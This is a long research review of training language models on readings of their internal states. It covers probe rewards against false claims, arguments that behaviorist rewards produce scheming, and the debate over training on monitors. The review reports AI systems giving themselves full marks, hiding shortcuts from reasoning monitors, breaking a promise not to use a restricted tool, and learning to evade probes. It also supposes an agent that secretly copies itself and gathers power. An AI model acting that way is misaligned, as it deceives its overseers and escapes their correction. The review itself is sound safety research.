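Prasad and colleagues use a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards to reduce a language model's false claims. They work at Goodfire, as do Fel and colleagues. The company sells a platform for training and debugging models with such methods, according to its *Build AI models the way you write software*.

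The model is Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels. Besides the two reward probes, which score retractions and corrections, Prasad and colleagues trained two probes to detect false claims. A localization probe finds where each factual claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false.

When the classification probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short reply. The reward for a retraction or correction is

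legibility × relevance × probe score,

where the probe score comes from whichever probe fits the model's choice. The original model judges legibility and relevance by reading the reply. Multiplying the three means that a reply can't earn much from a high probe score if it is unreadable or off the topic, which closes off some of the ways to exploit a frozen reader through text.

Because the reward probes read a frozen copy during training, the trained model can change its reward only by writing a different reply.

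The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, or false claims, than the original model. This figure includes help from the probes after training, since the system flags claims as the model writes and picks the best of 32 possible replies. Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 points into three parts:

- 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points come from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer, which makes the model more careful in the rest of it.
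- 13 points come from the retractions and corrections themselves.

The original model, which had no training on probe scores, achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same flagging and its own replies inserted. The reward therefore accounts for only part of the whole system's 58% reduction. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, so the model could in principle have learned Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers checked many of the grades by hand.

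Without inserted corrections, the model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it had not simply become more cautious about making claims. Its scores on standard tests also stayed about the same.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 replies, and the success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. A user can therefore run the system without keeping the frozen copy in memory. The result suggests that 360 steps of training had not disturbed the probes' ranking of replies, but the test would not reveal a drift that raised or lowered all the scores together, and it used only one training run.

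Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning to handle false claims was easier for the model than learning to evade the probe. They add that further training could change this.

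## Whether a reward should read an agent's thoughts at all

The probes that Prasad and colleagues used as rewards still worked after training. Even so, some researchers object to any training on a model's internal states, because developers may later need the same readings to check whether the model is honest. Others think it is more dangerous for rewards to ignore internal states, since an agent rewarded only for its visible behavior may learn to misbehave out of sight.

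### Rewards that see only behavior

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on things an outside observer could see, which are the agent's actions and the state of the world. The name comes from a school of psychology whose followers refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. Video-game scores and the grades that a separate model gives to a chatbot's replies are both behaviorist rewards. A curiosity reward is not, because it depends on the agent's own predictions.

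Byrnes argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce agents that scheme, meaning that they act cooperative while looking for chances to do something their developers would forbid. The argument has four steps:

1. A penalty for stealing applies only to thefts that someone notices, so it works just like a penalty for getting caught.
2. No supervisor notices everything, and an agent can't learn a rule without sometimes breaking it. Some violations therefore go unpunished and pay off.
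3. Training then supports "follow the rules" most of the time, but it supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" every time. The agent's motivation gradually settles on the version with the exception.
4. An agent that can plan will apply this motivation to opportunities it never met in training. For example, it might secretly copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there, which would help with almost any goal.

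Suppose obeying a rule earns 0.5, while stealing earns 1 if nobody is watching and −1 if someone is. Supervisors watch 90% of the time. An agent that always steals averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so training discourages always stealing. But if the agent can tell when nobody is watching, it can steal only then and average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, which is more than the 0.5 it would earn by always obeying. Watching 99% of the time only reduces this advantage from 0.05 to 0.005.

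The argument is weakest when the agent is unsure whether anyone is watching. In the example, stealing is then the better choice only if the agent is more than 75% confident that nobody is. Critics of Byrnes similarly argue that supervisors only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes answers that such supervision would stop the agent from misbehaving but not from wanting to, and his claim is about what the agent would do if it were sure of getting away with it.

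Developers could also set traps by giving the agent fake chances to misbehave and punishing it for taking them. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to recognize the traps but still want to misbehave, like a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts and will still escape if a riot leaves the gate open.

Byrnes grants that his argument isn't conclusive, because training often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward. His argument is about future systems that plan far ahead, and he thinks that training on human ratings has been too weak to make chatbots scheme. Most of a chatbot's abilities come from learning to predict human text, and developers limit how far the ratings can change it. He is less sure about models trained mainly on problems with automatic checks, and those models have often lied and cheated.

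### Rewards that read thoughts

A behaviorist reward for a statement that sounds honest is the same whether the agent fully believes the statement, believes it with 95% confidence, or doesn't believe it but expects the listener to. Byrnes therefore expects training to shape what the agent says but leave its motives free to drift. A reward that could read the agent's beliefs could be lower when the statement is insincere.

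*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) uses the human brain as its model for a reward that reads an agent's thoughts. Byrnes points out that people feel compassion for a friend they believe is suffering, even when they can't see or hear the friend. He concludes that the brain's reward must respond to the belief itself, which is a pattern of activity in a learned model of the world. He thinks our drives to follow norms and to think well of ourselves work similarly. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and one commenter on the post doubts that such a mechanism exists for anything as complicated as caring about another person's state of mind.

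A reward that reads thoughts also makes mistakes, so the argument against behaviorist rewards seems to apply to it too. Training will support "be honest unless dishonesty would go undetected" every time, but "be honest" only most of the time. To avoid detection, the agent now also has to fake the inner signs of sincerity. In the theft example, suppose a probe recognizes 80% of the plans to steal when nobody is watching. The agent can then steal safely only 2% of the time, and its advantage falls from 0.05 to 0.01. That is an improvement, but the agent still gains by stealing when it won't be detected.

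Byrnes agrees that the pessimistic argument applies to some rewards that read thoughts, including curiosity, which he thinks makes an AI harder to keep safe. He also thinks that training a language model directly on readings of its thoughts is "almost definitely a very bad idea", unless researchers someday understand models so well that no bad thought can go undetected. He defends only a brain-like design that learns beliefs and desires separately.

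In Byrnes's simplified picture, the belief part of the agent holds its thoughts and plans, and the desire part scores how good each one seems. Prediction errors update the beliefs, while rewards update only the desires. If the door robot worked this way, it would learn from its camera whether the door is locked. The reward would depend on that belief, and would change how much the robot likes the plan of locking the door but never how it encodes "locked". "The loop doesn't close," as Byrnes puts it, so no gradient would make the reward's reading of the belief less accurate. This separates rewards from beliefs more fully than detaching a probe score, which still leaves room for representation drift.

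In a note added later, he admits that this is too simple. Suppose an agent has two plans for deceiving someone, and only one triggers the reader. Learning from prediction errors won't create or favor the undetected plan, but if the plan turns up by chance, the reward will strengthen it. The agent might also reach it gradually if partly hidden plans already earn a little more.

People also get around their own social instincts, for example by unconsciously turning their attention away from whatever would trigger an unpleasant reaction. They may still know that someone is angry with them, but the knowledge no longer produces the reaction. Byrnes uses this to argue that a reader may stop working even if it reads something the agent needs, because the agent may keep a useful, accurate belief in a form the reader doesn't respond to.

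It is also unclear how to build this separation into a language model, which uses the same weights to predict text and to choose what to write. Commenters on Byrnes's post suggest applying the reward only to the parameters responsible for desires. One of them notes that such parameters may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model worse.

### The most forbidden technique

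In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued against letting a reward read an agent's thoughts. Byrnes quotes him: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts, but also some bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned this into a rule. Developers may train a model on its output, but never on the method it used to produce that output or on what researchers find when they inspect the method. He calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique" because it teaches the model to defeat the tool that would reveal its misbehavior, so developers lose the tool when they most need it.

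An invented example shows what developers could lose by training on a probe. Suppose 20 out of 100 trained models are deceptive, and a probe detects 18 of them with no false alarms. If the developers keep the probe out of training and discard the models it flags, 82 models remain, and 2 of them (2.4%) are deceptive. If they train on the probe instead, half of the 18 might become honest while the other half learn to hide their deception. All 100 models then pass, and 11 of them are deceptive. Training has nearly halved the number of deceptive models, but passing is now much weaker evidence that a model is honest. To match the 2.4%, training would have to make nearly all 18 honest.

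This comparison assumes that developers would discard an expensive model because of a probe reading. If they would release it anyway, training on the probe is the better choice in this example.

Keeping the probe out of the reward doesn't fully protect the probe either. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, an online post, compares training on inspection tools to natural selection. Each round of inspection removes the bad behaviors it catches, and further training creates new ones. Over many rounds, this favors behaviors that inspection misses. Something similar can happen more slowly if developers never reward a good probe reading but keep adjusting the training until the model passes.

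The post would permit the technique on two conditions. Developers must run their safety evaluations on the version of the model from before this training and trust the new version no more than the old one. They must also make the old version just as widely available. These conditions preserve a model that people can still read by inspecting it. But testing the old version can't reveal problems that the later training introduced.

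### Keeping some measures out of training

A narrower rule, associated with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, lets developers train on some measures of good behavior as long as they keep different kinds of measures out of training. Nobody can observe directly whether a model has good aims, so all training for good behavior relies on an imperfect measure, which might come from the model's output, its written reasoning or its activations. The rule permits training on any of these, provided that a trustworthy measure remains for checking the result.

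In the example above, suppose the developers held back a second probe that recognizes nine out of ten deceptive models, even among those that learned to hide from the first. It would catch about 10 of the remaining 11, leaving about 1 deceptive model in 90, or 1.1%, compared with 2.4% if they used the first probe only as a test. But if the second probe has the same blind spots as the first, it would catch none of the 11.

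The rule therefore depends on developers correctly judging that two measures are unlike. The measures may share blind spots from the start, which developers can check by comparing their mistakes before training. Or they may make different mistakes at first but get worse together when training optimizes one of them. Finding that out requires training a model on one measure and seeing what happens to the other, and a complete ban would rule out such experiments.

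### The case for studying it

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues for such experiments. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doesn't know whether companies should eventually train their best models this way. But internal states may reveal things that are hard to specify in terms of behavior, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons or behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Byrnes thinks behaviorist rewards miss these same distinctions.

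Nanda objects to special rules for training on internal states. All training optimizes a stand-in for what developers want, yet by convention developers train freely on behavior, avoid training on written reasoning and mostly ignore activations. He sees no reason in principle for these differences and thinks the right policy depends on facts nobody has established yet.

A commenter replies that the order matters, because activations produce the written reasoning, which in turn leads to the behavior. A developer who trains on behavior can still inspect the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still inspect the activations, but after training on activations there is nothing earlier to inspect. Nanda answers that activations can be measured in many ways, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. This is plausible, but it assumes that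 these measures differ in the way Kokotajlo's rule requires.

He also doubts that interpretability is currently good enough to serve as a final test, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector for language models. If he is right, the ban protects a tool that developers can't yet rely on. The ban's supporters could answer that the tool may improve, and that developers will then want to use it on models that haven't already been trained against it.

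The damage from the training may depend on what else the model could learn. Nanda expects gradient descent to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. The reader has to be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if an honest solution is available, defeating the reader only has to be harder than learning that solution. Prasad and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their probes survived.

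Others add that the answer depends on how well the reader captures the features behind the behavior. If a model can't disguise a feature without impairing its reasoning, training is more likely to remove the bad behavior than to hide it. A linear probe for plans to avoid being shut down would probably be a poor choice, because avoiding shutdown helps with many goals and the model may be able to represent such plans in other ways. Developers therefore need to ask how strongly the task favors the bad behavior and how much disguising it would impair the model's reasoning, though both are hard to measure in advance.

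Nanda worries more about retraining the probe repeatedly, say every 100 steps, than about using a fixed one. Retraining makes the reward harder to exploit, but it also pushes the model away from any representation that a probe can easily read. With a fixed probe, researchers can probably still train a new one afterward. He also expects less harm from a probe used to improve coding style than from one used to detect deception.

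The discussion under his post includes one reassuring precedent. Reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings, often end in a linear layer that works much like a probe, and years of training other models on their scores have not obviously ruined interpretability. But this is weak evidence, because the layer usually reads the activations of a separate model from the one being trained.

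Another commenter fears that companies will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide. Nanda thinks researchers could easily show this if it happened, and would have time to look because a large company's training systems are hard to change. A different commenter thinks the change would take only a few days.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can serve as a readable proxy for a model's internal state, although it may not include everything the model uses. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. They give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

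Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details of the run, which was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

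Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that their number also rose by 26%. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop is therefore much larger than the likely drop in shortcuts the model admitted to. Someone who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the model took more shortcuts than before.

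In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show whether the penalty also made shortcuts more common, since they might have increased anyway. Other models may react less strongly. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

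The result partly carries over to activations. Penalizing a probe score can also lead to semantic evasion, even when the score is detached or the reader is frozen.

A model generates its written reasoning word by word, so a penalty on the reasoning directly trains it to produce different words. A detached probe score puts no such direct pressure on the activations. A model can also act on reasoning it hasn't written down. Any shortcut it takes must still be produced by its activations, so evidence of the shortcut remains there, though the original probe may not detect it.

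Researchers also have more ways to check activations than written reasoning after a model has been trained with a penalty on either. They can fit new probes to other layers or other data, but if the model has stopped writing about its shortcuts, rereading the text can't recover what is missing. A penalty on written reasoning also spoils something people were reading directly, which a probe penalty doesn't do because people can't read activations without tools.

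Activations are the harder case in one respect, because there would often be no outside evidence for checking a reward that reads sincerity or motive. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts because the solutions contained signs of them. Sincerity and motive are also the states that Byrnes and Nanda most hope to read.

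## Do trained agents go after the inner reading?

Most of the formal results so far are about agents that maximize reward. If Turner is right that training need not make reward the agent's aim, a designer can learn little about a real network from a proof that the best policy fakes its inner state.

Training can strengthen a shortcut that a network finds by accident, so an experiment in which an agent raises its inner reading may not reveal why it does so. One way to find out is to change what the agent believes about its reward. Its behavior should change if it is aiming at reward and stay the same if it is only following a habit.

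### Needs that the agent can reset

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, in two small grid games. In one, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the other, it has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door. The agent gets a reward of up to 1 for finishing, and the reward is smaller if it takes longer. It also gets a reward equal to any drop in its three needs, and some agents have a button that sets all three needs to zero.

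The need reward has a ceiling. If D₀ is the drive at the start of an episode and D_T the drive at the end, the drops add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75,

because all the levels in between cancel out. An agent that never finishes the task therefore earns at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each game and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by finishing the task and pressing the button once or twice on the way. A perfect planner would do that, so an analysis of incentives would not predict that agents abandon the task.

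The trained agents almost always abandoned the task when the button was available. In the first game, 71 of 80 training runs solved the task without the button, but only 2 of 80 solved it with the button. In the second game, all 20 runs solved it without the button and none of 20 solved it with the button.

The agents' behavior was close to random, so it doesn't show that they became addicted to the button. At the slower of two rates of need growth, they pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than an agent choosing evenly among its seven actions would. At the faster rate, they pressed it on 19% to 27% of steps. Metoyer summarizes the result as PPO failing to learn the task, which is a more cautious claim than saying it learned to tamper.

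Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps, which probably keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75 maximum. The trained agents earned 93% to 96% of that maximum. A random agent therefore has little to gain from the need reward except by timing its presses better, and these frequent small rewards may make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. In the first game, 79 of the 80 runs with the button reached the goal at least once, typically early in training, but few learned to do it reliably.

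A small penalty of 0.1 per button press solved the problem, with all 20 runs solving the first game, compared with 3 of 20 at a penalty of 0.01. In a simplified version of the game, a perfect planner would stop pressing once the penalty passed 0.0114, because the button mostly brings relief that finishing the task would bring anyway. The penalty that worked was well above that threshold. The experiment included no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which training recovers is unknown.

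The need reward was useful. In the setting with the clearest comparison, 11 of 20 runs solved the game with the task reward alone. Adding the need reward raised this to 20, but also adding the free button lowered it to 1.

Metoyer also studied "farming", where an agent repeats a rewarded event, such as dropping a key and picking it up again. Some agents without the button learned to do this when their needs grew quickly. Farming was bad for the task, and it also earned the agents a poor total reward because their other two needs stayed high. At the fastest growth rate, the farmers averaged a total reward of −0.94, while the best solution earned at least 0.97 on every layout.

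Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, nine of which failed. Several concern normalization, a common step in PPO that rescales each batch's estimates of how much better or worse than expected the actions turned out.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula based on need growth, discounting and bonus size predicts farming | Changes in discounting and bonus size did not have the predicted effects |
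| Agents rewarded only once per event don't farm | The test labeled all 10 as farmers, because its rule also caught agents that merely prolonged the episode |
| Agents farm because they discover farming before the goal | Starting agents near the goal made no difference (10 of 20 farmed, against 9 of 20) |
| Bigger bonuses cause more farming, and normalization removes this effect | No agent farmed without normalization, whatever the bonus |
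| Needs that grow back speed up learning | They did not |
| Normalization makes agents press the button repeatedly | Every agent with a free button did so, with or without it |
| Agents keep pressing at a price of 0.1 and fail the task | All 20 runs solved it |
| Farming also appears in the second game | It appeared briefly, then stopped |
| Many agents partly learn the task before losing it | Only 7 of 77 did |

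The failures make it hard to trust any simple account of when a learner will be distracted. Metoyer reported them along with the successes, which makes the main result more credible. But that result comes from only two small games and one learning algorithm, and Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep trying random actions.

The button ruined the agents' training even though they had almost no reason to prefer it to the task. This result is awkward for the formal work because removing an incentive was not enough to protect training.

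### A model that grades itself

Africa and Ting's self-grading scheme gives a model an incentive to award itself full marks. They prove that if an action always brings the maximum reward of 1, and honest work brings at most r on average, then the best policy always takes that action. The honest action earns at most r now, while the other earns 1, and the honest action can at best match the other's later rewards, so the other action's advantage is at least 1 − r. A model that averages 0.6 when honest would therefore gain at least 0.4 by giving itself full marks.

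They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. Each model trained under three conditions:

- **Control:** an outside score of the answer sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its answer, but the outside score still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade is the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so comparing them separates the effect of the reward from the effect of asking for a grade.

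On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and by 0.55 under Honest, so the model was overconfident even when its grades earned no reward. Part of this gap may come from the accuracy measure, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. A decent summary in different words would score low, so a fair grade for it would look inflated. On film reviews, which have clear answers, the gap under Selfgrade was only about 0.20.

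Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward. But under Selfgrade a correct answer earns nothing extra unless the model grades it higher. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do much of the arithmetic and nothing in the reward trained it to stop.

A model can learn to do this without understanding where its reward comes from. If it sometimes gives itself a 1 and sometimes less, giving itself a 1 earns more reward than average, so training strengthens that behavior. The experiment confirms the theorem's prediction but doesn't show that the models reason like the agent in the theorem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* doesn't show such reasoning either. It put language models in games with deliberate loopholes, including self-evaluation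 and reward tampering, and found that the models often learned to exploit them.

### Rewarding confidence

A model can't simply announce a high value for its self-certainty, the measure that Intuitor uses as a reward. It comes from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the value at one position is

self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ ln(V × p_j),

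and Intuitor averages this over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The formula has no term for whether the answer is right.

Even so, the method can work. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Intuitor did as well in math as training on checked answers, and carried over better to writing code. A simplified example shows how a model could improve without new information from outside. Suppose 100 questions have two possible answers each, and the model's reward is the probability it gives to the answer it chose. On 70 questions it gives the right answer with probability 0.6, and on the other 30 with probability 0.4. At first it gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% right. The likelier answer always gets a higher reward, so training strengthens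 it until the model gives only that answer and gets 70% right.

That is the most this process can achieve, since the model now gives the wrong answer to the other 30 questions with full confidence. The reward can keep rising, though, if the model produces text that is easier to predict. Suppose a real solution gives an average confidence of 0.95, and repeating one stock phrase to the end gives 0.999. If the model ever produces that repetition, training will favor it, and accuracy will collapse.

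Intuitor computes its reward from the model being trained, so each update changes the reward. When training makes a text more likely, it usually makes the model more confident in the words of that text, so the same text earns a higher reward the next time. Confidence therefore tends to rise, whereas a probe score may drift in either direction. This drift happens even though the training algorithm treats the score as a constant.

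*No Free Lunch: Rethinking Internal Feedback for LLM Reasoning*, also from 2025, compared self-certainty as a reward with two measures of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. Early in training, these rewards improved the math of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, at least as much as rewards based on checked answers did. With further training, performance fell below its starting level. Models that could already follow instructions gained little, perhaps because their probabilities were already concentrated on a few answers. These results are what this mechanism would produce, and they fit Lu and colleagues' warning about confidence rewards. Stopping early or using the signal selectively looks safer than training on it to the end.

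When Intuitor used a frozen copy of the model to measure confidence, the model in training learned to raise its average confidence by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers. The answers grew longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in the same test with a reader that was updated along with the model. The failure resembles semantic evasion of a frozen probe.

As with self-grading, selection is enough to explain these failures. If repeating a phrase raises a model's measured confidence, training can reinforce the repetition even if the model has no information that its confidence is being measured.

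### Do models aim at their grader?

Testing what a model aims for requires changing what it believes about its reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior.

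They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. Instead, they trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as though a claim were true. In one set of documents, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. In a second set, the preferences are the other way around. Each set trains its own copy of the model, and the measure is

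gap = rate of a style when the grader rewards it − rate of that style when users prefer it.

The grader's and users' preferences need to conflict because, in early tests, models that learned one party's preference tended to assume the others shared it. Without that conflict, a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions of o3 favored the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. How much they favored one of the other parties over another changed much less, so the model is unlikely to have simply become more obedient to whatever it read.

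In a further test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often after reading documents that described a grader that rewards task completion as it did before reading any documents, so it hadn't learned to lie from them. The large change came from the other set of documents, which made it honest when it believed that honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues take this as some evidence that the late version's good behavior depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

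To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also compares models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models, but much less in another that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

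This is the best evidence so far that training can produce the first sense of incentive, in which an agent acts on a prediction about its reward. The two copies of o3 had the same history of rewards and differed only in what the documents had led them to believe, so a fixed habit can't explain why they behaved differently. The study also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. When researchers pushed the model's activations away from its representation of a grader, its behavior changed and its reward in training fell.

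The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. The o3 tests also cover only certain coding tasks, and they can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal.

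The graders in the documents also judge code and conduct, not activations. A model can easily switch styles to score well with a code grader. To score well on a probe, it would have to know what the probe measures and be able to produce it, and none of these studies tested whether a model can do that.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it and the model has no plan to acquire it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait goes together with success. In a toy experiment, a trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones.

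An inner reading can also rise in this way. Suppose a confidence probe responds to 60% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. If training on checked answers raises the share of correct solutions from 50% to 90%, the probe's response rate rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. The reward never used the reading, so the rise alone is weak evidence that a model is pursuing it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

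An invented example shows why. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the strength of any strategy that succeeds in it. In each environment, the model can use a trick that works only there or a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The general strategy starts one ten-thousandth as strong as each trick. With one environment, both double 20 times, so their ratio stays the same. With ten environments and two rounds in each, each trick doubles only twice while the general strategy doubles 20 times, ending up about 26 times as strong as any one trick.

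The post *Physics of RL* studies a toy model of the same competition. Reward-seeking can dominate after training even when it is very unlikely at the start, if the environments are varied enough. Both arguments assume that the general strategy succeeds across environments. They also apply to careful reasoning and, as long as graders reward it, to doing what the user wants. Varied training therefore favors reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but not necessarily over honest work.

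Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a related reason to expect reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is a single, simple goal that applies everywhere, and unlike scheming, it doesn't require the model to keep working out how high scores serve some distant aim. But other goals have the same advantages, such as getting a high return from each separate action or being deployed. A model that cares about being deployed would give up reward now if that helped it stay in use, so it might not raise an inner reading even when it could easily do so.

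Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could reveal the classic reward-seeker. Developers offer a model real control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated system, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its present reward has no reason to refuse, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it. But the test depends on the model believing the offer, and training the model on its response could teach it not to believe the next offer.

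## Does a penalty without gradients change the representation?

Two studies from November 2026 penalized language models with a live probe whose score was detached, so no gradient could flow through the score into the activations. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe still worked well after training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that the same text scored much lower after training. The disagreement matters because a live, detached probe takes little compute and needs no second model.

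### The dispute over detached scores

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, an online post, presents the case for detaching the score. With a policy gradient, the update then contains only the text term, so no part of it directly trains the model to write the same text with different activations.

Suppose one layer of a network stores a belief as (0.2, 0.8), and the next layer reads the first number as "locked". If the weights change so that the first layer stores (0.8, 0.2) and the next layer reads the second number instead, the network still produces the same texts with the same probabilities. But a probe that reads the first number now returns 0.8 instead of 0.2. More generally, a network can rotate its features in many ways without changing its behavior. A policy gradient depends on changes in the probabilities of texts. Such a rotation changes none of them, so the gradient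 has no component in that direction, however much the rotation would improve the probe score.

The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning exists to reach goals that have no usable gradient. The activations produce the text, so they are part of the policy. If the model sometimes writes a text that earns the reward for cheating without triggering the probe, training will reinforce it. If this happens once in 10,000 attempts, a run with 400 updates and 256 attempts per update (102,400 attempts in total) would contain about ten such texts, even if training did not make them more common. A slower method also gives the model more time to explore before the penalty removes the bad behavior.

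This is a good argument that semantic evasion will occur, but the argument for representation drift needs a further step. At any given moment, the weights and the text together determine the activations, so training can only favor one text over another, not one set of activations over another for the same text. Suppose the model can present a cheat as a trick, which scores 0.8 on the probe, or as routine test code, which scores 0.3. Training favors the second version. If the update also makes the model represent cheating in general as routine code, the first version's score may drift down to 0.5, although no gradient passed through the probe.

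The dispute is therefore about side effects. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* concedes that a penalty favors any strategy whose activations happen to incur a low penalty, while ordinary training has no term that depends on activations. Like Nanda, it suggests that the damage may depend on how easily the model can find an honest way to earn a high reward.

The argument for detaching also depends on the training method. Evolution strategies select whole networks, so if two networks write the same texts, the method keeps the one with lower probe scores whether or not the score is detached.

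In February 2026, before either study, Nanda wrote that he did not know how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients through it. A commenter on his post guessed that training with gradients through a probe would probably break only that probe, whereas a model that learned from rewards alone might learn to avoid other probes too.

### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the numbers from one file and submits arithmetic expressions. The prompt states a range that contains the target. A second file states the target, but the model is told not to open it. The model can take an honest shortcut, because the target is always the lowest number in the range.

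A solution earns 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second, and less on later attempts, down toward 0.8. The model can therefore earn the maximum either by reading the forbidden file or by noticing the pattern in the targets. The researchers used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem.

They built two kinds of reader for layer 19. One was a probe trained on the original model's activations as it called a tool, with labels for whether the call was allowed. The other was a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples of cheating minus the average on examples of correct work, all from unrelated software tasks. Each attempt's score was the reader's highest score on any of its tokens, measured in standard deviations from the average of its group of 32. The penalty was up to 0.4 per standard deviation.

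For example, a model that peeks and solves the problem at once earns 1, but a score two standard deviations above the average lowers its reward to 0.2. An honest solution on the second attempt earns 0.9, and a score half a standard deviation below the average raises the reward to 1.1.

The researchers computed the score in three ways:

- with a live reader and a detached score;
- with a live reader and an attached score;
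- with a frozen reader in a separate model, Qwen3.6-35B, which read the same text and used its own direction for the concept.

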